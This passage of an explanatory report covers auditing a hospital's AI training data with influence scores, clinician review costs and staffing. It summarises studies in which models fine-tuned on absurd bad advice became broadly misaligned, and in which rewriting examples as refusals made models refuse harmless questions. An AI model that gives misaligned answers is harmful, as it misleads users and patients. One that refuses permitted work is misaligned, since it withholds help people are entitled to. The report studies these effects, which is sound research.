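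The table sets the career-advice results given earlier beside those of other removals. WildGuard is the harm classifier they compared with the influence scores.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

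The influence scores contained information that WildGuard's ratings lacked. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples left 4,720 pieces of bad advice in the data, and the resulting model was misaligned four times in ten.

Removing far more examples would not necessarily have helped. A model trained on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, was slightly more misaligned than one trained on all of it. Training on the most influential 5% raised the misalignment rate to as much as 60%, about three times the rate from the least influential 5%. The top 1%, or 59 examples, restored most of the misalignment when the researchers repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

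The most influential examples tended to be absurd. One advised a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential ones were closer to what a poor adviser might say, such as telling a nurse that nursing experience would be of little use in a customer service job. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but selecting examples by influence changed the misalignment rate more than selecting them by an AI judge's ratings of such qualities.

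The milder advice is more worrying for a hospital than these rates of general misalignment suggest, because bad medical advice would harm patients even if the model were not misaligned in other ways. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model still gave bad advice on the subject of its training almost 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

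Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad and good advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated worst took out more bad advice, but removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment slightly more. Training on only the fifth that either method rated safest produced no misalignment.

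A classifier can be better at recognising bad examples while influence scores are better at picking out the ones that matter most, so the hospital could use both. But it shouldn't expect a general safety classifier to do as well on its data, because a wrong diagnosis is often less obvious than the bad advice in this experiment, much of which was ridiculous.

Rankings differ between models, so a removal list made for one model may not suit the next. If every example is bad, the hospital should discard or rewrite the whole set. Clinicians can recognise this from a small random sample. If they read 50 random answers from one supplier and find 45 wrong, they have no reason to rank the rest.

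Removal is more promising when the bad examples are few and the rest are sound, as in the SafeTulu experiment. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, planted 97 unsafe answers among about 41,700 acceptable ones. A classifier flagged fewer than 200 suspects, and people had to check only those by hand. Software then used the confirmed cases as the target set for scoring the rest. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining made the model safer.

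### Rewriting influential answers

Deleting an answer can only stop the model from learning something, while rewriting it can teach the model something better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same examples. It studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as "When will artificial intelligence take over the world?"

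They scored 64,000 general fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, using EK-FAC and 300 target questions. They then selected the 1,600 examples with the most encouraging scores and the 1,600 with the most discouraging ones. One discouraging example was a confident comparison of two obscure pieces of music, given to a user who had asked whether the model even knew them. For each group, the researchers tried four changes:

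- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- replacing each answer with one of 80 stock phrases that decline to answer
- replacing each answer with one of 20 stock phrases that agree to help

The researchers retrained four models from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. An AI judge decided whether the models had abstained.

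Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights and other numbers of examples didn't help. Rewriting the examples worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced answers with refusals to answer.

| Model | No change | Random answers rewritten | Encouraging answers rewritten | Discouraging answers rewritten |
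|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 refusals anywhere in the data might make a model refuse more, so the comparison with random examples matters most here. Rewriting random examples as refusals raised abstention by no more than about 5 points, while rewriting the influential ones raised it by 7 to 21. Influence scores can therefore help identify which answers to rewrite, even when deleting those answers has little effect.

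The rewriting also caused some needless refusals. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to about 71% after the researchers rewrote the encouraging answers and to 68% after they rewrote the discouraging ones. The side effect was more serious when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmful requests. Rewriting the encouraging examples as safety refusals raised the model's score on a test of disguised harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for excessive caution, from 0.52 to 0.25. A hospital model with this fault might refuse to tell a nurse how to treat an overdose.

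Bad rewriting can also do far more damage than bad deletion. When the researchers replaced 1,600 randomly chosen answers with phrases such as a promise to comply with any request, the score on disguised harmful requests fell from 0.79 to 0.35. Deleting 1,600 randomly chosen answers lowered it only to 0.76. If the hospital lets software draft rewritten answers, a clinician should read each one before it enters the training set.

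No specialist wrote the replacements in this study, and a stock phrase is much simpler than a medical answer because one refusal fits thousands of questions, while each corrected diagnosis contains different facts. Luo and colleagues consider the method most natural for behaviours such as abstention and refusal. At the hospital, that might mean teaching the model to ask for an ultrasound of the heart when the examination alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. The training gain in the MedCalc-Bench audit is more direct evidence for factual corrections, although software produced those labels.

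### Removing a robot's training data unseen

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, used influence scores to remove training data for a simulated wheeled robot, without anyone judging the individual examples. The robot avoids obstacles using a control barrier function, a rule that limits its commands. Two settings determine how cautious the rule is. A neural network predicts how dangerous different values of these settings would be, and the robot uses the least cautious values that seem safe.

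The researchers simulated 1,500 drives, 236 of which ended in a collision or with the robot stuck. They trained the network on 1,050 of the 1,500 and scored each training drive with TracIn. A drive's effect on errors in dangerous situations made up 70% of its score, and its self-influence made up the other 30%. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of these drives and retrained the network.

The network's typical prediction error fell about 36%, from 4.39 to 2.83. On a course with 16 obstacles, the robot collided three times with the original network and not at all with the new one. With a single obstacle, it did equally well with either network.

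These results are less convincing because the researchers did not compare them with removing a random 10% of the drives. The sample sizes are also puzzling. Removing 10% of 1,050 drives should leave 945, but the paper lists 661. The sizes of all the reduced sets fit a starting total of 735, which is 70% of 1,050, so the researchers may have split the data a second time and tested the new networks on different drives. Removing 5%, or about 37 drives, lowered the error by 33%, and removing four times as many lowered it by the same amount, as one would expect if something other than the removed drives caused most of the improvement.

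The scores also relied on dangerous cases from the test data, which makes the test less independent. The paper proves that a controller with a sufficient safety margin stays safe if the prediction error never exceeds a certain limit, but the experiment measured the average error. Deleting strange drives could lower the average while making the worst errors larger. Some of the deleted drives may have been simulation glitches, and others near-collisions that the robot needed to learn from. An engineer could have replayed the hundred or so highest-ranked drives to separate the two.

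### Checking that an audit worked

The robot study shows why the hospital needs to plan its comparisons before it changes any data. If its clinicians find 250 faulty answers, the developers should train the model on four versions of the data.

| Training set | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Original answers | – |
| 250 random answers removed | The original, to see how much a smaller set matters |
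| 250 faulty answers removed | Random removal, to see whether the review found the right answers |
| 250 faulty answers corrected | Removal of the same answers, to see whether correcting them was worth the effort |

They should train each version several times with different random seeds, which control the starting point and the order of the data. In the bad-advice study, each trained model gave 440 answers, so chance alone could easily shift its misalignment rate by two points. One run of each version could not have reliably shown a five-point difference, but 12 could. The hospital could reasonably start with five runs of each version, and should add more if the results overlap.

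The test questions must be separate from the target set, because the developers used the target set to choose what to change. They should set the test questions aside before scoring anything and remove close copies of them from the training data. Two specialists should also check the answers, since errors in a test set can hide an improvement. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found that neither removing nor flipping suspicious labels in a set of 870,514 apps improved the model. But the test labels came from the same process as the training labels and contained the same kinds of error, so the test could not show the full benefit of cleaning. Removing more data also did more harm. The AUC fell by 0.0003 without the 7,598 apps that three detection methods all flagged, and by 0.0232 without the much larger group flagged by one method.

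Correcting 250 answers out of 100,000 will probably not change the hospital's overall score. The developers should therefore write new test questions about the subjects the clinicians corrected, such as heart murmurs and insulin, and report those results separately. They should do the same for rare diseases and groups of patients, or they could miss a loss like the one on the 888 photographs.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) shows a good way to test how label changes affect different groups of patients. It relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the altered data and ten on the original, and tested all twenty on clean labels. Where the images gave little indication of a patient's group, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where the group was easier to recognise from the images, accuracy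 fell more for the group with the wrong labels, a difference that an average over all patients could have hidden.

The hospital should also test for side effects, including refusals of harmless questions and losses of general ability. Some changes will be ones nobody thought to test for. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes how researchers searching its preference data for the causes of harmful compliance also found that training had made the model more willing to write stories in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas, an effect no ordinary safety test would cover. The hospital would have a chance of noticing other unexpected changes if it compared the old and new models' answers to a few thousand real questions from staff and had clinicians read the answers that changed most.

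Finally, the developers should add every change to the review record, with the old and new text and the action taken. They should also note which model, target set and scoring method were used to select the answer for review. If the new model does worse on kidney patients, they can use the old text to undo half of the changes that concern kidneys, retrain, and narrow down which ones caused the problem.

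## What expert review costs and how it is staffed

The hospital's 2,000 judgements would cost $30,000 at six minutes each and $150 an hour. With two clinicians reading each answer, those judgements would cover fewer than 1,000 answers. An audit meant to remove a large share of the errors has to cover several times as many answers, so the hospital needs to know what each correction will cost.

### A worked example

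Every input in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers in the training set | 100,000 |
| Share that are bad | 2% (2,000 answers) |
| Answers reviewed, from the top of the ranking | 5,000 |
| Share of the reviewed answers that are bad | 20% (1,000 answers) |
| Share of those that the reviewers catch | 90% |
| Readers | Two per answer, and a third for 15% of answers |
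| Time per reading | 6 minutes |
| Pay | $150 an hour |

The 5,000 answers need 10,750 readings. These take 1,075 hours, a little over half of one physician's working year, and cost $161,250. The reviewers correct 900 bad answers, at about $179 each. Another 1,100 bad answers stay in the training set because the reviewers missed 100 and never saw the other 1,000.

The same calculation as a formula is:

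cost per correction = (readings per answer × hours per reading × hourly pay) / (share of reviewed answers that are bad × share of those caught)

The numerator is 2.15 × 0.1 × $150, or $32.25 for each answer reviewed. The quality of the ranking affects only the denominator, but it can change the result twentyfold.

| Share of reviewed answers that are bad | Corrections | Cost of each | Bad answers left |
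|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random selection) | 90 | $1,792 | 1,910 |
| 5% | 225 | $717 | 1,775 |
| 10% | 450 | $358 | 1,550 |
| 20% | 900 | $179 | 1,100 |
| 40% (a perfect ranking) | 1,800 | $90 | 200 |

Reading all 100,000 answers would take 21,500 hours and cost $3.2 million. It would leave only 200 bad answers, but each correction would cost $1,792, the same as with random selection.

The assumption that 20% of the reviewed answers are bad is probably optimistic, since that is ten times the share in the whole set. When Min and colleagues had people check real preference pairs, the top of their better ranking contained 3.6 times as many mislabelled pairs as a random sample. With the same improvement, only 7.2% of the reviewed answers here would be bad, and the cost of a correction would rise to about $498. However, 13% of the random pairs in that study were mislabelled, so a tenfold improvement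 was impossible.

The audit's cost rises in proportion to reading time. At three minutes a reading, it costs $80,625, or $90 per correction. At twelve minutes, it costs $322,500, or $358 per correction. But hurried reviewers miss more errors. If halving the time to three minutes also halved the share of errors they caught, each correction would still cost $179, and 450 more bad answers would stay in the data.

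### When reviewers damage good answers

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never spoil a good answer. If they wrongly change 2% of the 4,000 good answers they read in the worked example, they damage 80 of them. The net gain then falls from 900 to 820, and the cost per net correction rises to $197.

With random selection and the same mistake rate, the reviewers repair 90 answers and damage 98. If they read the whole set, they repair 1,800 and damage 1,960, so the hospital spends $3.2 million and ends up with slightly more bad answers. Review breaks even when about 2.2% of the selected answers are bad. A damaged answer may matter less than a repaired one, for example if the reviewer only added a needless warning, but reviewing good data still does some harm.

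This is also the main argument for paying a second reader. Suppose one clinician catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly changes 8% of the good ones. Reviewing all 5,000 answers alone, this clinician would cost $75,000, repair 800 answers and damage 320, for a net gain of 480. Two such readers, with a third to settle disagreements, would catch about 90% of the bad answers and wrongly change just under 2% of the good ones, if their mistakes were independent. The extra readings would cost $86,250 and raise the net gain by about 340, mostly because fewer good answers would be damaged.

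Reader disagreement itself costs little. If a third reader had to settle 40% of the cases instead of 15%, the audit would cost $180,000.

The cost model includes the verdict on each example but not the writing of a new answer, which could cost much more. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project for OpenAI that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions, which took about two hours each. If a physician paid $150 an hour spent that long on each of the 900 corrections, the rewriting would cost $270,000, more than the whole review. Fixing a misplaced decimal point takes seconds, so the actual cost depends on which kinds of error the audit finds. Computing the influence scores costs very little by comparison.

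### What specialists earn

Mercor recruits specialists to train AI models and has made their pay much easier to find out. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a physician who formerly taught emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions drawn from her practice, some in a patient's words and some in medical jargon, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria they write with others in their field. This work resembles reviewing training examples, except that the answers come from the model being trained.

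About $150 an hour seems a reasonable estimate of an American physician's pay. Mercor's job listing *Medical Expert* offers $130 to $180 to doctors with at least two years of practice in the United States. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, reports $110 to $250 for doctors in Mercor's network. Twenty-three physicians reported their pay to Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*. Their median was $170 and the range was $100 to $420, but people who volunteer such figures may not be typical.

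Rates differ widely between platforms. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The worked example would cost about $40,000 at the first rate and $193,500 at the second. The category includes both nurses and doctors, so the hospital probably could not hire a cardiologist at the $37 rate.

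A company that builds robots or driving software would need other experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites Bloomberg on advertised hourly rates, which were up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for a civil rights attorney.

The hospital would pay more than the reviewer receives because the platform keeps a share. Gold reports that Mercor paid out more than $1 million a day when its annualized revenue was over $500 million, so roughly 73% of the revenue reached the specialists. Later figures in Dagens PS, over $4 million a day in payouts and $2 billion a year in revenue, give the same share. At that rate, a reviewer who earns $150 costs the hospital about $205, and the audit costs about $221,000.

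### How long a reading takes

Few relabelling projects publish the hours their experts worked, but Ding and colleagues' Shanghai project gives a rough idea. Its 160 physicians handled about 2,260 items each in two months. If they worked full time, they had about nine minutes per item if one physician read each item, or four and a half if two did. Part-time physicians would have had less. Six minutes is plausible for a medical answer with its reasoning, but cases that require checking a guideline will take longer.

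Images can be much quicker to review. Bangert, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective*, cite studies in which drawing an outline on a medical image took 2 to 15 minutes but checking an existing label took only 10 to 20 seconds. They estimate that three people would need 24 person-years in total if each labelled 100,000 images from scratch at ten minutes per image. If each person outlined only 10,000 images and spent 20 seconds checking the software's label on each of the other 90,000, the total would fall to 3.2 person-years.

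If each reading takes 20 seconds, the worked example costs about $9,000, or $10 per correction. Reading all 100,000 images costs about $179,000, only a little more than reviewing 5,000 written answers. A hospital that has simple image labels and can afford this could have every image read without ranking them first.

Doing so has two drawbacks. Readers who work that quickly can see the existing label, so they will probably accept some labels they would not have given themselves. The 2% mistake rate would also apply to every good label in the set. In practice, large projects have relabelled only part of their data. Bernhardt and colleagues mention two such efforts on a public collection of 112,000 chest X-rays. One, led by Google Health, had radiologists review about 4,500 selected images, and the other relabelled 30,000 chosen at random.

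### Whether the specialists exist

Official forecasts show large shortages of doctors, but the estimates vary a good deal. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects that the United States will be short 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038. A year earlier, the agency's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 for 2037.

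The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts Britain's shortage of radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. About four in five heads of radiology departments know of patients who got worse because understaffing caused delays. Auditing training images takes radiologists away from reading patients' scans, so patients may wait longer.

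One audit makes hardly any difference to a national shortage. The United States has 839,108 physicians in patient care, and the worked example needs about half a year of one physician's time. The difficulty lies in finding the right specialty. Only 7,011 of those physicians are endocrinologists. Endocrinology and cardiology are also among the five specialties that the recruitment firm AMN found in greatest demand relative to their size, according to American Medical Association's *Are physician salaries going up for your specialty?*

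If a fifth of the reviewed answers concern diabetes, the hospital's two endocrinologists have 215 hours of reading between them. At two hours a week each, that takes just over a year. The other specialties might finish in a month, so the hospital should look for outside endocrinologists first.

AI companies are competing for the same experts. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the company's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in making them sound scarce.

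### Four ways to staff a review

The prices for employed specialists and contractors in this table come from published pay figures. The other entries are judgements about what each arrangement usually involves.

| Reviewers | Price | Speed | Confidentiality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed specialists | About $194 an hour in salary | Slow to hire, quick once in post | Data stay in the hospital | Weak, especially if they wrote some of the answers |
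| Contractors from a platform | About $150 to $340 an hour with the platform's share | A week to several months to start | Needs special terms for patient records | Fair, but they may want the next contract |
| A clinical partner, such as another hospital | Negotiated | Months, for the agreement | A contract can cover patient records | Good, unless the partner will profit from the model |
| Outside auditors | Quoted for each job | Slow, because they must first learn the system | Needs full access under contract | Strongest, if they choose the cases |

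The recruitment firm AMN reported an average starting salary of $403,000 for physicians, according to a summary by the American Medical Association. That is about $194 an hour over 2,080 working hours, excluding benefits. On this measure, employing a physician costs about as much per hour as hiring one through a platform. Employment makes sense if the hospital expects to audit every new version of its data, because reviewers who stay get better at the task and remember earlier decisions. For a single audit of half a person-year, contractors are the easier choice.

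Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)* describes one such contract. Physicians need board certification and an active licence, which Mercor verifies, and they take an AI interview of about 20 minutes. Mercor then invites them when a project needs their specialty. Its terms state that the work will not involve confidential information from any client or institution. A hospital could therefore send invented questions and answers, but not patients' notes. For contractors to review real records, the hospital would need to sign a separate agreement or remove everything that identifies a patient.

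Outsourcing expert review saves much less if in-house staff have to recheck the work, a common worry in British radiology. Hospitals there spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing and on extra paid shifts for their own and temporary staff. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 86% of radiology leaders worry about the quality of outsourced reports and 90% worry that the reports need double-checking. These leaders may be biased, because their departments want the money for permanent posts, and the reports concern patients rather than training data.

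How the hospital pays reviewers also affects how carefully they read. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when a task ran over. A clinician paid this way loses money by looking up a guideline. The hospital would do better to pay for the hours worked and use planted errors to identify careless reviewers.

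### Reviewers without the qualifications

There have been repeated reports of unqualified people judging medical answers. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on six of Google's contract workers and on internal documents. The workers had no specific expertise but assessed chatbot answers on subjects including medication doses, and deadlines could be as short as three minutes per answer.

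The Guardian later reported a similar problem. Raters with no special expertise had to verify AI answers on highly complex subjects, including medical guidance, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. In another Guardian article, summarised in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, AI workers complained of unclear instructions, little training, unreasonably short deadlines and having to assess medical answers they were not qualified to judge. The SlashGear writer had done such work for other companies and also found the deadlines too short.

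Several groups of workers have described this, so it is hard to doubt that it happened. Their accounts don't show how common it was or whether a mistaken rating ever taught a model something false. SlashGear also mentions wrong answers about liver tests in Google's search summaries, but nothing connects those errors to the raters.

The cost model shows how hiring low-paid reviewers can waste money. Suppose unqualified reviewers earn $20 an hour, catch 40% of the bad answers and wrongly change 10% of the good ones. These figures are invented, but not extreme for people judging insulin doses without training. The review costs only $21,500, but it repairs 400 answers and damages 400, so the hospital ends up with as many bad answers as before.

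### How much AI reviewers can read

The main dispute about staffing is whether experts have to do most of the reading. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a Stanford paper, argues that AI reviewers should read everything and experts should take only the disputed cases, because a developer can always buy more computing time but cannot easily get more hours from physicians.

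Suppose AI reviewers read all 100,000 answers and dispute 85% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. They would dispute 6,600 answers, of which 1,700 are bad. If experts read only those 6,600 and catch the same share of bad answers as before, they make 1,530 corrections for $212,850. Having five AI copies read every answer, at ten cents per reading, adds $50,000 in computing costs. The total is $172 per correction, slightly less than in the worked example, and 470 bad answers remain instead of 1,100.

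An AI reviewer that good would do much of what the influence ranking does, and the ranking would then be used mainly to decide which disputes the experts read first. But the result depends heavily on how often the AI raises false alarms. If it objected to 20% of the good answers, experts would have 21,300 disputes to read, and each correction would cost $482.

When the Stanford physicians' answers showed that the AI consistently misapplied a scoring rule, the team also revised its labels for other cases that used the same rule. One physician's review could therefore correct many labels, including those for cases the physician never read. The cost model does not account for this.

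The other view is that experts must read the examples independently because AI reviewers share blind spots. The five copies of one model used in the Stanford audit may have had this problem. If each copy independently missed an error 20% of the time, all five would miss it about three times in 10,000, but they would miss it every time if it came from a scoring rule they all misunderstood. The risk is greatest when a similar model wrote the training answers, because the reviewers may approve mistakes they would have made themselves.

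So far, direct comparisons have favoured AI over clinicians. In the Stanford audit, physicians sided with the AI's labels far more often than with the original ones, and in Kim and colleagues' study the AI agent recognised more emergencies than the clinicians did. But the audit could not reveal errors common to both sets of labels, and Kim and colleagues had only other clinicians' opinions to measure against. Neither study compared models trained on AI corrections with models trained on expert corrections of the same training examples.

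AI assistance doesn't automatically save time. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, more than half of British radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, and nearly three quarters of those say it has had no effect on their workload. Experts who have to read a long AI objection before every verdict could easily be slower than experts who read only the answer.

For written answers, the AI-first arrangement is still better, as long as the hospital pays to check it. Clinicians should read the disputed answers blind, along with 1,000 random answers that the AI passed, which would cost another $32,250. If the AI performs as assumed above, they will find about three bad answers among the 1,000. If it shares the writers' mistakes and misses half of the bad answers instead of 15%, they will find about ten. If they find that many, the hospital should bring in an AI reviewer from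 another developer or have experts read more of the answers.

Experts also share blind spots, such as an outdated guideline they all learned. An AI reviewer that looks up the current guideline may catch an error that a panel of endocrinologists would miss, so the hospital should not let the clinicians settle every dispute without giving a reason.

### When to spend the money elsewhere

The first expense should be a review of a small random sample. Having clinicians read 300 answers costs about $9,700 and gives a rough estimate of the share that are bad. If that share is well below 2%, reviewers will mostly read good answers even when the ranking works well.

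A physician who spends two hours on a new answer at $150 an hour produces it for $300. Finding a bad answer to correct costs more than that when fewer than about 12% of the reviewed answers are bad, not counting the cost of rewriting it. If the ranking is ten times better than random selection at finding bad answers, this happens when fewer than about 1.2% of all the answers are bad. New answers are also the only remedy when the training set is missing examples, as with the diabetic children in Koh and Liang's experiment. Twenty new cases of a disease that appears only once in the training set would cost $6,000 and could help patients with that disease more than dozens of corrections elsewhere.

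Labelling more examples of a common kind improves a model much less. Bangert and colleagues trained a model to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and Covid-19. After people had labelled the most informative 5% of the images, the model was 93.1% accurate, compared with 93.7% when every image was labelled. Only 4% of the images showed Covid-19, so overall accuracy could be high even if the model did poorly on them. A hospital should therefore check accuracy on its rare cases separately before it stops labelling.

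A hospital should pay to check its test set before it pays for a large audit. The Stanford team found that the original MedCalc-Bench labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. A hospital with a test that faulty could reject a good model or fail to notice that its audit had worked. Having two clinicians check a test set of 1,000 questions, with a third where they disagree, costs $32,250, a fifth of the price of the worked example.

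For the most dangerous errors, a safeguard on the finished system may protect patients better than cleaner data. Pharmacists could set a maximum insulin dose, and software could hold any answer that exceeds it until a person has checked it. This works regardless of which training answers caused the error, including any of the 1,100 that the audit left in the data. No simple limit can catch a wrong diagnosis, so once the dose limit is in place, the hospital would get more from its cardiologists' review time than from its endocrinologists'.
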